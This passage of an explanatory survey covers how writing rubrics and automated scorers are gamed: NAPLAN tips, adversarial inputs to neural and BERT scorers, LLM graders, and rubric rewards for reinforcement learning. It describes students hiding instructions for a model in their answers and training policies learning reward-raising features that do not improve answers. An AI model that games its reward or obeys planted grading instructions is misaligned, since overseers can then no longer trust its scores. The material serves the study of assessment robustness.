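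A human check should remove many of these mistakes, provided the rater reads the essay before seeing the software's warning. Under Pearson's rules, if the software and the rater both misjudge an essay, the candidate can lose every mark for it, whereas a GRE reader who treats shell neutrally and makes the same mistake would disregard a few sentences and mark the rest.

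## National writing criteria in Australia and England, 2008 to 2026

Australia's national tests, NAPLAN, began in 2008 and cover children in Years 3, 5, 7 and 9 (Klenowski and Wyatt-Smith, 2012, *The impact of high stakes testing*). The writing test is a single essay or story. ACARA, the authority that runs it, publishes the rubric, a set of marked samples and a list of words sorted by spelling difficulty. Anyone can therefore look up much of what earns marks, whereas a GRE or PTE candidate often depends on a coach to work out which sentences earn them.

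### Ten criteria and 48 marks

Students have 40 minutes for the NAPLAN writing test, including five to plan and five to edit. Markers use ACARA's *2026 NAPLAN Writing marking guide* (2026) to score persuasive essays on ten criteria, for a maximum of 48 marks. Ideas are worth 5 marks and spelling 6. Spelling, punctuation, sentence structure and paragraphing together are worth 20. The *2012 Marking Guide* (2012) has the same ten criteria. The rubric for stories is very similar, with character and setting in place of persuasive devices.

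Some marks depend on a judgment of quality. For example, ideas must be "highly persuasive" to get full marks. Other marks need little more than counting. Four precise words or phrases, such as "citizen" or "global warming", are enough for 3 out of 5 on vocabulary. Three persuasive devices of at least two types earn 2 out of 4. One sample essay got those 2 marks for two statements of opinion and two sentences with "if".

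The spelling mark depends on which words a student chooses as well as on how well the student spells. A student who spells every word correctly but uses only simple and common words gets 3 out of 6. A 4 requires at least two words classed as difficult, such as "habitat" or "chocolate", and a 5 requires ten. For a 6, the student must spell everything correctly, apart from a rare slip, and include either 15 difficult words or ten difficult words and some challenging ones, such as "guarantee".

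### Perelman's guide to a top score

Perelman, who had coached students for the old SAT essay, examined this rubric in 2018. He recounts in *Reports and media coverage* that the New South Wales Teachers Federation, a teachers' union, first hired him to argue against computer marking and then commissioned a critique of the writing test itself. He produced a report, *Towards a new NAPLAN*, and a list of 15 tips for a top-scoring essay, which appears in the federation's *NAPLAN fosters bad writing* (2018). Perelman argued that publishing the tips would give all students the same chance, and that high scores from students who used them would show what the test really measured.

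Only one of the tips names the criteria it targets, so the table matches the others to the criteria they seem to fit. The last column gives an estimate, based on the wording of the 2026 guide, of what a competent but empty essay could score.

| Criterion | Maximum | Perelman's advice | Likely mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | 6 | Call the reader "you" and ask questions | 3 |
| Text structure | 4 | Write five paragraphs, with a thesis at the end of the first and "In conclusion" at the start of the last | 3 |
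| Ideas | 5 | Repeat the ideas in the question, and admit an exception in the next-to-last paragraph | 3 |
| Persuasive devices | 4 | Use "I believe that" and "We all know that" | 2 |
| Vocabulary | 5 | Put two adjectives next to every noun | 3 |
| Cohesion | 4 | Start sentences with "Moreover" or "However" | 3 |
| Paragraphing | 3 | Use the five-paragraph form | 2 |
| Sentence structure | 6 | Include a sentence of the form "Although x, y" | 3 |
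| Punctuation | 5 | None | 3 |
| Spelling | 6 | Memorise difficult and challenging words, and avoid any word you can't spell | 6 |
| Total | 48 | | 31 |

Spelling is the clearest case, because a student can earn all 6 marks without making any sense. Here is an invented paragraph for an essay on zoos:

> Moreover, it is the responsibility of our community to guarantee that no animal suffers from disease, drought or poor hygiene. We all know that a powerful predator without supervision is the enemy of its habitat. Has competition for chocolate and furniture ever produced a miracle?

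It contains 13 of the guide's examples of difficult words and two of its challenging ones. If the rest of the essay had no spelling mistakes, it would meet the requirements for a 6. The separate marks for vocabulary and ideas should be lower, because the guide rewards words that suit their context. Perelman also told students to repeat the memorised words. This probably wouldn't help, because the comments on the sample essays list each correctly spelled word only once.

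Some of his other tips could lower a student's cohesion score. He recommended repeating words throughout the essay and using "this" without a noun after it. According to the marking guide, essays that score only 2 for cohesion typically repeat nouns clumsily and use pronouns that don't clearly refer to anything.

A score of 31 is well short of the top, but *Review of the NAPLAN marking rubrics for Narrative and Persuasive Writing* (Humphry, 2020) puts the average Year 7 student at around 30. The formula would therefore help weaker writers most, provided they could spell and punctuate well enough to use it. The remaining 17 marks mostly require effective and sustained writing, which is harder to memorise. Perelman's tips and the estimate of 31 are both predictions based on the marking rules, not results from an experiment in which markers scored essays written to the formula.

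Markers may also not judge the ten criteria separately, even though each has its own score. Humphry, a researcher at the University of Western Australia, compared pairs of marks given by one marker with pairs given by two different markers. The combination of 5 for vocabulary and 6 for spelling was twice as common when one person had given both marks. A marker who dislikes an empty essay may therefore mark it down on every criterion, which would limit the gain from gaming just one. But marks for spelling and vocabulary seemed to influence each other, so a list of hard words might also earn undeserved marks for vocabulary.

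Time pressure could make this more likely. Perelman guessed that a marker scored ten essays an hour and spent 90 seconds reading each one, which would leave 270 seconds to decide ten marks, or 27 seconds each. He had not timed any markers, so the figure is rough.

ACARA replied that Perelman had unfairly compared NAPLAN with tests designed for other purposes, and that its guide concentrated on "the fundamentals of effective writing", meaning spelling and grammar (quoted in Education Career's *NAPLAN writing criticised*). This priority is reasonable for eight-year-olds but less convincing for Year 9 students, who are about 14 and are marked on the same rubric. It also doesn't explain why a child who spells every word correctly should need ten difficult words to score above 4.

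### Signs of the formula in classrooms

Teachers and coaches used the rubric as a plan. The Conversation's *Too many adjectives, not enough ideas* includes a secondhand story about a boy who wanted to end his narrative mid-word, as the main character was murdered. His teacher wouldn't let him, because the rubric required a full concluding paragraph and a "clear resolution".

Coaching companies still sell word lists. Scholarly's *NAPLAN Vocabulary Boost Pack* (2025) offers "250 High-Impact Words & Phrases" and divides words into simple, common, difficult and challenging, matching each category to a range of vocabulary scores. Those four categories come from the spelling criterion. The vocabulary criterion rewards precise words that fit the argument, and a plain word may do that better than a challenging one. The pack is not evidence that word lists raise students' marks.

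National results give some weak evidence that the formula harmed strong writers. The Australian Education Research Organisation (AERO, 2022) examined high-achieving Year 9 students' marks out of 6 for sentence structure in persuasive essays. The share who scored 5 or more fell from 21% in 2011 to 9% in 2018. A 5 is the lowest mark that requires a variety of sentence structures, while a student can get a 3 or 4 with a few types that are mostly correct. Years of practising the safe types could have caused this decline, but so could stricter marking or a change in the topics, and the figures can't distinguish between these causes.

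### Machine marking and the reviews of 2020

ACARA had wanted computers to apply the rubric. According to an ABC News fact check, the software would have used the same marking guides as human markers and sent a person any writing it could not recognise. In September 2017, Australia's education ministers agreed in principle that a computer and a person would both mark every essay written online in 2018, according to a communiqué from their Education Council.

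They changed their minds that December and announced it in January. The NSW Teachers Federation's *Robo-Marking offline…for now* (2018) quotes the council's chair, Susan Close, who said that NAPLAN would not use automated scoring and that any later change would depend on further research. ACARA maintained that the technology was potentially viable and told iTnews, in *Govts dump NAPLAN robo marking plans*, that the decision was meant to "allay" concerns. Perelman and the union had won, but human markers still had to apply the counting rules, the part of the rubric that a computer could apply most easily.

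Two 2020 reviews of the rubric, written for ACARA and without union backing, agreed with much of Perelman's criticism. The first, *WAR* (2020) by the Australian Council for Educational Research (ACER), called NAPLAN writing an "already-strong" program but found that technical skills outweighed composition. Audience, ideas, and character and setting were worth 15 of the 47 marks in the version for stories, and the other criteria were worth 32. The review noted that some experts would reverse those weights.

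ACER also objected to counting. If a criterion requires three persuasive devices, a student can meet it with three crude ones, while a student who uses one or two sophisticated devices very well may fall short. Counting slows markers down, because they stop to ask a supervisor whether something qualifies. The same evidence can also count several times. A very short essay, for example, loses marks for audience, vocabulary and cohesion, although these are supposed to be separate qualities. Children take a separate NAPLAN test of spelling, grammar and punctuation, so a poor speller may lose marks in both tests.

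As an alternative, ACER described three tasks of 10 to 15 minutes, each on a different kind of writing and marked on only a few criteria. This would make a single memorised plan less useful, but no child would write anything long, which ACER acknowledged as a drawback.

In the second review, Humphry recommended fewer criteria, no rules based on frequency, and a holistic mark for the most capable writers. He also thought strong writers should automatically get full marks for spelling and punctuation, so that nobody needed to show off with difficult words.

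A broader review followed in August 2020. Victoria, New South Wales, Queensland and the Australian Capital Territory had commissioned it from Barry McGaw, Bill Louden and Claire Wyatt-Smith (Premier of Victoria, *Expert Panel Recommends New Standardised Test*, 2020). Their *NAPLAN Review* (2020) recommended substantial changes to the writing test, in response to the long-standing criticism that it encouraged formulaic responses. It also recommended renaming the tests, holding them earlier in the year and moving the Year 9 test to Year 10.

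Governments accepted the earlier date. Xinhua's *One third of Australian students failing to meet numeracy, literacy benchmarks* (2026) reports that 1.2 million students took the tests in March 2026, instead of in May as before. But the tests were still called NAPLAN and still included Year 9. The 2026 marking guide keeps the ten criteria and the count of difficult words, eight years after Perelman told students to memorise such words.

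### England's all-or-nothing rule

England had a different problem, caused by how it combined its criteria. At the end of primary school, when pupils are 10 or 11, teachers judge whether each pupil's writing has reached a national standard. *A review of approaches to assessing writing at the end of primary* (2019), by England's exam regulator, Ofqual, describes how the rule for this judgement changed. From 1995 to 2012, the assessment used broad descriptions and a "best fit", so strengths could make up for weaknesses. Critics thought this was too flexible and didn't ensure that pupils had covered the whole curriculum. In 2016, England therefore adopted a "secure fit", which required a pupil to meet every statement listed for a standard.

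This rule prevents the trade-off that made Perelman's spelling advice attractive. Under NAPLAN, 6 marks for spelling can offset weak ideas. Under secure fit, a pupil who fails a statement about organisation can't make up for it with semicolons. But each statement is now worth the entire standard. If a pupil has a 95% chance of satisfying each of ten independent statements, the chance of satisfying all ten is

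$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60,$$

and with 20 statements it falls to about 0.36. Real statements overlap, so the true chances would be higher, but a long list can still fail many good writers for one omission.

The rule also changes what is worth teaching in the last weeks of the school year. Suppose a pupil writes funny, well-organised stories but has never used a semicolon, and the list includes semicolons. One correct semicolon in the right piece of work would change the result in a way that better stories would not, so a teacher who supplied a sentence that needed one would be giving the only help that counted under the rule. As with Kentucky's portfolios, the teacher who coaches the pupil also judges the work.

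In 2018, England loosened the rule so that a teacher could overlook a particular weakness if the pupil was otherwise securely at the standard and the strict rule would have given an inaccurate result. A pupil who wrote good stories but didn't use semicolons could now meet the standard. The change also restored some of the discretion that the government had removed two years earlier, because teachers had to decide which weaknesses to overlook.

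Pupils of this age also take a separate test of spelling, punctuation and grammar. In October 2026 the Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank, proposed scrapping the test and no longer publishing individual schools' results, according to Kenney (2026) in *Scrap SPaG test and replace scaled SATs scores, report says*. Scrapping the test would remove one set of technical targets, and ending publication would reduce the pressure on schools to aim at any target.

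### Choosing between two essays

In comparative judgement, a judge reads two essays and decides which is better, without using a list of criteria. Many judges each compare several overlapping pairs, and a statistical model turns their choices into a scale. Students therefore have no criterion to satisfy by memorising ten difficult words.

The usual model is the Bradley–Terry formula. It gives each essay a quality $\theta$, and the probability that a judge prefers essay A to essay B depends only on the difference:

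$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{\theta_A-\theta_B}}{1+e^{\theta_A-\theta_B}}.$$

If A has a quality of 1.2 and B has 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the probability that A beats B is $2.23/3.23$, or about 69%. Nobody knows the qualities beforehand, so a computer finds the values that make the judges' choices most likely. If A beat B in 15 of 20 comparisons and nothing else were known, the best estimate of the difference would be $\ln(15/5)$, or 1.10.

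Judges don't have to compare every pair. If the odds are 3 to 1 that A beats B and 2 to 1 that B beats C, the odds under the model are 6 to 1 that A beats C. Thirty essays make 435 possible pairs, but 150 comparisons are enough for each essay to appear ten times.

Humphry used this method to check the NAPLAN rubric. Rubric scores and the scale from paired comparisons correlated very highly, so the rubric put ordinary essays in much the same order as the judges did. But students with 3, 4 or 5 for punctuation overlapped heavily on the comparison scale, as did students with 2 or 3 for paragraphing. Above about 30 marks, essays of similar quality on the comparison scale could have quite different rubric scores. Humphry thought that markers' habit of giving high marks together was exaggerating the differences between strong writers. In support, he found that NAPLAN writing scores were about 25%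 more spread out in Year 9 than in Year 5, with no similar increase in reading.

### How reliable the choices are

The usual measure of reliability for comparative judgement estimates how much of the spread between essays is real. If $V$ is the variance of the estimated qualities and $E$ is the average squared standard error, the reliability is

$$R = \frac{V-E}{V}.$$

With $V = 4$ and $E = 0.6$, for example, $R$ is .85.

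The dispute is mainly about adaptive pairing, in which the computer pairs essays that seem close in quality. This saves time, since comparing a superb essay with a terrible one adds little information. But it can also make lucky essays look better than they are. Suppose judges compare eight equally good essays by tossing a coin, and after each round the computer pairs winners with winners and losers with losers. After three rounds, one essay has won every time, and its last opponent had won both of its earlier comparisons. The formula gives extra credit for beating strong opponents, so it rates the essay higher than it would after three wins against randomly chosen ones. The estimates spread out, $V$ grows, and $R$ overstates how consistent the coin tosses were.

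A safer check is to have two separate groups of judges compare the same essays and then correlate the two scales, though this measures only how well the groups agree. The computer must choose the pairs for each group separately, or the same chance results early on could influence both scales.

### Length and neatness without a rubric

If judges choose the longer of two equally good essays 60% of the time, the extra length is worth $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, on the Bradley–Terry scale. If the writer of essay B added enough padding to gain this much, essay A's chance of winning would fall from 69% to 60%. Adding judges with the same preference would make the estimate of B's quality more precise but would not remove the inflation. This danger is plausible because high-school teachers preferred wordy essays in Williams and Hake's experiments.

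The evidence on neatness is more encouraging, at least for older students. In 2019 research by Humphry and a colleague, experienced NAPLAN markers seldom considered spelling, punctuation or paragraphing essential when they compared essays at or above the level of an average Year 7 student. Those three criteria make up 14 of the rubric's 48 marks. But markers can be influenced by things they don't consider essential, and a page full of errors may put a reader off before the argument begins. Handwriting is now a smaller concern because, according to ACARA's FAQ on the writing test, only Year 3 students still write the NAPLAN essay on paper.

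Workload is a bigger obstacle for a national test. If each of 1.2 million essays appeared in ten comparisons, judges would have to make 6 million choices and read essays 12 million times. Teachers would also receive no marks for separate criteria, although ACER doubted that NAPLAN's ten marks were as informative as they looked.

Language models could make the choices for much less money, and the same formula would turn those choices into a scale. But a million choices by one model would all be subject to any biases that model has, whereas a million people would not all have the same biases. If the model tended to choose longer essays, the scale would be very reliable but would rank long essays highest. A direct test would be to show the model pairs in which one essay is a padded copy of the other, reversing the order half the time in case it tends to choose whichever comes first.

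## Neural networks and language models as essay graders, 2018 to 2026

BABEL's inventors could target e-rater's features because ETS had chosen them by hand and published most of them. From about 2016, researchers built essay scorers without hand-chosen features, using neural networks that learn from marked essays which patterns accompany high marks. The networks store these patterns as numbers that nobody can easily interpret. This could make gaming harder, since a coach can't tell students to raise a feature that has no name. Many of these networks also process words in order, so they might distinguish "a curfew prevents crime" from "crime prevents a curfew", which e-rater's vocabulary comparisons could not.

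Neural scorers were still trained on human marks for essays that students had mostly written in good faith, as earlier scorers were, so they could learn the same proxies for writing quality.

### Essays with their sentences shuffled

*Neural Automated Essay Scoring and Coherence Modeling for Adversarially Crafted Input* (Farag, Yannakoudakis and Briscoe, 2018) tested whether a neural scorer was sensitive to the order of an essay's sentences. The scorer was a network that Kaveh Taghipour and Hwee Tou Ng had published in 2016, then among the best available. It processes an essay one word at a time, updates a list of numbers after each word, averages the lists and turns the average into a mark. Farag and colleagues trained it on data from the Automated Student Assessment Prize, a 2012 competition whose data many later studies also use. The data contain 12,976 essays on eight questions by students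 in grades 7 to 10.

Studies of this kind usually report agreement with human markers as quadratic weighted kappa:

$$\kappa = 1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}.$$

$O_{ij}$ is the number of essays that a person marked $i$ and the program marked $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the number expected if the program had assigned its marks at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Because the differences between marks are squared, an error of two marks counts four times as much as an error of one. The neural scorer's kappa was .74.

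The researchers then shuffled the sentences of each high-scoring essay in ten different ways, which left the individual sentences intact but made the essay incoherent. A scorer that took sentence order into account should nearly always have rated the original above its shuffled copies. This one did so in 43% of comparisons, below the 50% expected by chance. The averaging step is probably part of the reason, because a sentence contributes similar numbers wherever it appears.

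Farag and colleagues addressed this by adding a second network that processed three sentences at a time and estimated whether they belonged together. The combined system flagged any essay whose ordinary mark was much higher than its coherence mark, and gave it zero. It ranked originals above their shuffled copies 77% of the time, while kappa on real essays fell only to .72. It wrongly flagged about 4 real essays in 1,000. A simpler fix, training the essay scorer to give shuffled essays zero, reduced kappa on real essays to .45, partly because the scorer then gave zeros too often.

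As with ETS's advisory for BABEL essays, detecting the nonsense separately worked better than relying on the scoring model to penalize it. The coherence network has a similar limitation, since it can miss empty sentences that a student has put in a sensible order.

### Full marks for random letters

Automated short-answer scorers are supposed to judge the content of a student's answer and ignore how well it is written. In *Don’t take “nswvtnvakgxpm” for an answer*, Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020) tested two of these scorers on nonsense answers. They generated 25,000 wrong answers to ten questions, one of which asked how pandas resemble koalas and how both differ from pythons. Some answers were random letters, some were words or phrases drawn at random from real answers, and others were correct answers with the words in random order.

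One scorer was an older type that counted words and short groups of letters, and the other was a neural network. The neural network agreed better with human markers on real answers, with a kappa of .77 against .67, so a testing company that considered only agreement would have picked it. But it was easier to fool with nonsense answers, giving zero marks to only 53% of them, while the older scorer gave zero to 77%.

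The string of letters in the study's title got full marks from the older scorer on a chemistry question. The scorer counted groups of letters so that a student who wrote "bambboo" could still get credit for "bamboo". But in the chemistry answers, the pairs "ns", "nv" and "kg" tended to appear in answers with high marks, probably because they occur in words such as "constant" and "investigation" and in the abbreviation for kilogram. The neural network also gave marks to more than 90% of the random-letter answers to a physics question.

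Making the scorers stricter would hurt honest students. Without using letter groups and single words, the older scorer rejected nearly all nonsense of most kinds, but it would also have rejected correct answers with many spelling mistakes. Adding shuffled answers to the training data was the best compromise, because the scorer then rejected most of the nonsense with the least loss of accuracy on real answers.

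A scorer's weaknesses can also depend on the answers used to train it. In *A Multilingual Dataset of Adversarial Attacks to Automatic Content Scoring Systems*, Laarmann-Quante, Chandler and colleagues (2024) trained scorers of the older type on different sets of English answers to the same question. One trained on 300 students' answers gave marks to every answer made of words from unrelated texts. Two others, trained respectively on 328 answers by paid online workers and 1,704 students' answers, rejected them all. Human markers had given zero to only 43 of the 300 answers, compared with 176 and 168 in the other two sets, so the first scorer may have been trained on too few wrong answers to detect one.

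### Keywords during the pandemic

In 2020, American students fooled a much simpler scorer used by Edgenuity, which offered more than 300 online courses for secondary schools. Over 20,000 schools were using Edgenuity six months into the pandemic. Lazare Simmons, a 12-year-old in Los Angeles, got 50% on his first history assignment. According to Fox Business' *Students outwit remote-learning algorithm to boost grades*, which summarises a report in The Verge, he noticed that the mark arrived less than a second after he submitted his answers. His mother, Dana Simmons, realised that a program had marked them. Lazare began adding lists of keywords to his answers and got 100%.

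This worked because an answer to a question with keywords got 100% if it contained at least one of them and 0% if it contained none, according to Edgenuity's website, as quoted by The Independent. A student told The Verge that submitting keywords when "completely clueless" worked "more often than not". Another found the keywords online nine times out of ten, but left them out of some answers to avoid suspicion. Other students found they could get full marks by copying the question into the answer box, according to Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system*.

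Teachers could review the marks, and short answers were only a small part of the students' work. The program was also not trained on marked answers, so the episode is not evidence about neural networks. But it shows that children with no technical knowledge can work out a scoring rule from their own marks and share it. The gamed answers also came from students who were being graded, whereas researchers wrote or generated nearly all the gamed answers in the studies of neural scorers.

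### Large changes that didn't matter and small ones that did

Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, examined why neural scorers make such mistakes. They tested three, including one built on BERT, an early language model. For each essay, they calculated how much every word contributed to the mark:

$$A_i=(x_i-b_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(b+\alpha(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

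$F$ is the scorer, $x$ is the list of numbers that represents the essay, and $b$ represents an empty essay. The calculation moves gradually from the empty essay to the real one and, for each number, adds up how strongly the mark responds to it along the way. These contributions add up to the mark.

The researchers then deleted the words that contributed least to the score. With a quarter of the words gone, the BERT scorer kept at least 95% of its agreement with human markers. Deleting 40% of the words changed another scorer's marks by less than 1%, although it left many sentences ungrammatical. In an essay about library censorship, the third scorer gave no credit to any word after the first 30% of the text. Singla and colleagues concluded that the scorers worked much like programs that count words and ignore their order, even though their designers had built them to do more.

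Adding just three words to a 350-word essay could also change the mark the same scorers gave it by 50%. These words tended to occur in training essays with a particular mark, and the scorers had learned to associate them with that mark whatever the rest of the essay said.

A student could not easily copy either experiment. The calculation requires access to the scorer's internal numbers, and a useful combination of three words may look arbitrary. In this respect, neural scorers are probably harder to game than e-rater, whose weaknesses a coach could quickly explain. But a coach who can submit essays and see the marks, as on a practice website, could find some of these words by trial and error.

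Such weaknesses matter most when no person reads the essay. Singla and colleagues mention that public schools in Ohio were using automatic scoring without human readers by the time of their study. They also report that students in Utah lost marks for using keywords relevant to the question and gained marks for unrelated content. These accounts are brief and secondhand, and they don't establish how many students the scoring affected. But ETS's usual defence, that a human reader would catch a bad essay, can't apply to a test without human readers.

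### Padding a 54-word answer

Pasting the same text twice earned undeservedly high scores from e-rater in 2001, and the trick still worked on some newer scorers. Ravindran and Choi found in 2025 that duplicating an essay raised its score by an average of 0.93 on a scale from 1 to 6 when the scorer was built on a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. Walsh and Ivan (2026) cite this result in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* and try the same trick on a scorer that uses much more capable models.

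Their scorer marks answers to a test of personal and professional skills. In one question, two friends leading a group project disagree about how strict the schedule should be, and the student has to explain how they could have planned the project better with the group. Models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series check the answer for signs of the skill, such as a suggestion for resolving the conflict, and a regression combines these into a mark from 1 to 5. The regression step resembles e-rater's, but the features concern what the student proposes instead of word length or the number of main points.

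Walsh and Ivan chose 545 answers by 318 students, spread across all 30 questions and the full range of marks. They added four kinds of text to each answer and scored it again. The effects below are in standard deviations.

| Text added | Average length in words | Average mark | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 3.11 | |
| The whole answer again | 107.4 | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| A sentence naming the skill being tested | 61.6 | 3.09 | −0.01 |
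| A summary of the situation in the question | 95.7 | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| A stock sentence | 66.0 | 3.28 | 0.16 |

Duplication lowered the marks, and summarising the question barely changed them despite adding over 40 words, so length alone did not raise marks with this scorer. The comparison is less confounded than most of the evidence on essay length because each answer serves as its own control.

The stock sentence did raise marks slightly, by an average of 0.17 points. It read "I would approach the situation in a respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental manner", which a student could memorise and add to almost any answer. A weak student could probably gain more than the average. The standard deviation of the marks fell from 1.17 to 1.02 when every answer included the sentence, which suggests that poor answers gained more than good ones. Some of the gain may be deserved, since respect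 is relevant to a question about teamwork, but the scorer gave credit for a promise to be respectful that did not explain how. Walsh and Ivan tried only one such sentence and recommend testing others, alone and in combination.

They also added random spelling errors to the answers, which had little effect until they involved more than 30% of the characters, when a person could hardly read the text. They then had a language model rewrite the answers at different reading levels. They called the effect very small or negligible between versions up to about six school grades apart. Over the whole range, though, the average mark rose from 2.89 for the simplest versions to 3.22 for the most complex, a larger difference than the stock sentence made. The scorer may have given higher marks for sophisticated language, or the simplest versions may have lost some of the original ideas.

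In the last experiment, Walsh and Ivan paired answers with the wrong questions. The average mark fell from 3.11 to 1.69 when the new question tested a different skill, but only to 2.38 when it tested the same one. So an answer about collaboration kept some of its credit on a question about different people and a different disagreement. A student who memorised a well-written general answer for each skill might score higher than these mismatched answers did, although the study did not test this.

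These results are encouraging, but they can't be applied directly to essay tests. Duplicating a 54-word answer produces an obvious repetition that a longer essay might hide better. The test was not meant to measure writing quality, and its designers wanted the scorer to ignore spelling and style. A writing test has to reward good vocabulary, which makes it harder to avoid rewarding a list of impressive words. Students took the test mainly for feedback, with little at stake. Both authors work for Acuity Insights, which runs the test and built the scorer, and they studied no other company's system.

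### Listing every possible diagnosis

*Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea of what retraining can achieve. It used 71 questions from an exam for medical students in the United States and Canada. A typical question describes a patient and asks for the most likely diagnosis. The scorer finds the most similar answer that people have already marked and gives the new answer the same mark if the two are similar enough.

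This worked extremely well on real answers. The researchers then simulated three strategies a student might use without knowing the answer: copying words from the patient description, summarising it, or listing the right diagnosis along with plausible wrong ones. The exam's rules count such a list as wrong. The table shows how often each strategy passed.

| Strategy | Before retraining | After retraining on all three strategies | After retraining on only the other two |
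|---|---|---|---|
| Copied words | 6.1% | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| Summary | 18.9% | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| List of diagnoses | 43.5% | 4.1% | 6.7% |

Lists did best because an answer that contains the right diagnosis resembles other answers that contain it. Suppose a student has narrowed the diagnosis to three possibilities, one of them right, and can't choose between them. Guessing would succeed a third of the time, while listing all three would have passed about 44% of the time before retraining and only 4% afterwards. Retraining would therefore make guessing a much better strategy than listing.

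The last column shows how well the scorer handled a strategy it had not seen in training. Training on the other two strategies helped greatly with summaries and lists, but not with copied words, which passed slightly more often than before. All the gamed answers were simulated, so real students might find a strategy that the training examples did not cover, and they would keep looking for new ones. Samant, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments*, report that the detection rate of Pearson's template detector fell after each release as test takers switched to new templates.

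In the medical study, GPT-4 also marked 100 answers of each kind, given only the question and the answer. Without any retraining, it accepted 1% of the lists and 3% of the summaries, but 11% of the answers made of copied words. Its explanations of its marks suggest that it sometimes used its own medical knowledge to work out the diagnosis from the description of the patient, and then gave the student credit for an answer that contained no diagnosis.

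### Language models on full essays

Most tests of gaming on language models use short answers. The evidence on full essays mainly shows how well the models agree with human graders. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) had several models mark about 1,500 essays from a 2024 trial of Estonia's digital school-leaving exams. They gave each model the official rubric one criterion at a time and asked it to explain its reasoning before choosing a mark from 0 to 3. There were nine criteria, for a maximum of 27 points.

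The models had no marked Estonian essays to learn from, which removes one cause of the older scorers' bias towards length. A language model may still score long or fluent essays higher for other reasons.

On the ninth-grade essays, the best model's total differed from the mean of two human graders by an average of 2.66 points. On the twelfth-grade essays, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 4.68 points more than the human graders, whose average was just under 14. Telling the model to be less lenient reduced the gap only to 4.27 points.

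If the bonus had been the same for every student, the examiners could have subtracted it. It would be more serious if the extra marks went mostly to fluent essays with little content. Karjus and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models marking academic writing tended to reward fluency over reasoning. Their own comparison of marks can't show whether that happened here, because students had little reason to game a trial exam and some didn't take it seriously. A padding experiment with these essays could help to settle the question.

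Human graders were also imperfect. In Estonia's real twelfth-grade exam in 2024, 8.5% of essays needed a third reading because the first two graders disagreed too much, and 60% of the 96 appeals raised the student's mark.

The evidence on agreement is also mixed for short answers by schoolchildren. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) combined 890 results from studies that used the same ten questions. GPT-type models generally agreed with human markers less well than models such as BERT, which take in the text on both sides of each word. GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, given only instructions and examples, did worse than the baseline programs of 2012. Both models were old by late 2026, and newer ones may do better. How hard a question was for human markers did not predict how hard it was for the models in these studies, so a school can't assume that a model will be reliable on the questions that teachers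 find easy to mark.

Hardy also asked ChatGPT to mark the same third-grade essay twice, changing one word in the instructions to describe the student as white or Black. The essay got 1 out of 2 when the student was described as white and 0 when described as Black. One pair of marks could differ by chance, since a chatbot may give different answers to the same request, but Hardy cites other studies with similar findings.

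European law requires more human involvement than Ohio had. The European Union's AI Act treats systems that evaluate students' learning as high-risk, and Karjus and colleagues conclude that Estonia could not let a model mark an important exam without meaningful human control. They propose that teachers or trained assessors remain responsible for the final marks. Their oversight would also give some protection against students who hide instructions to the model in their answers, an attack that doesn't depend on the scoring criteria.

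Language models make the long-standing practice of gaming a rubric by trial and error much easier. A student preparing for e-rater needed a practice site, and a student preparing for a human examiner could get only a few essays marked. Having GPT-4.1 mark all the ninth-grade essays on nine criteria cost about $20, or less than three cents an essay, and the researchers published their instructions. If an examination board used a public model with a published rubric, any student could have a hundred drafts marked for a few dollars and keep whatever raised the score. Some of those changes would be improvements that the student learned from, but others would only suit that model. The student would still have to write the drafts, whereas a language model in training can produce thousands of answers for another model to mark.

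## Rubrics as training rewards for language models, 2025 to 2026

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by trial and error. The model in training, called the policy, writes several answers to the same question. Another program gives each answer a number, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make answers like the highest-scoring ones more likely. The reward doesn't identify which part of an answer raised it. Over thousands of questions, any feature that tends to raise the reward becomes more common, whether or not it improves the answers.

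Reinforcement learning works well for mathematics and programming, because a program can check the final answer or run the code. Medical advice, however, rarely has one correct answer. For such tasks, developers had often trained a reward model to predict people's choices between pairs of answers. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI objected that reward models need a great many comparisons and tend to pick up superficial preferences, such as for longer answers. They gave each question its own rubric instead. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, add that a rubric lets developers see why an answer earned its reward and choose which qualities to reward. Schools had adopted rubrics for similar reasons.

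### From rubric to reward

Gunjal and colleagues used about 20,000 medical questions and 20,000 science questions. Language models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, with seven or eight criteria per question on average. During training, the policy wrote 16 answers to each question, and a second language model, the verifier, decided whether each answer met each criterion. If $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 when the verifier says yes and 0 when it says no, the reward is

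$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Dividing by the total weight keeps every reward between 0 and 1, so that questions with long and short rubrics count equally.

One of the rubrics is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 mEq (a unit of dose) for a full correction, but the reference answer recommends about 150 mEq because a rapid correction could harm him. The table shows the marks for two invented answers under this rubric. Answer A calculates the 780 mEq and recommends giving all of it. Answer B recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but doesn't show the calculation.

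| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose should be a partial correction | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the steps leading to 780 mEq, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | No | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | No |
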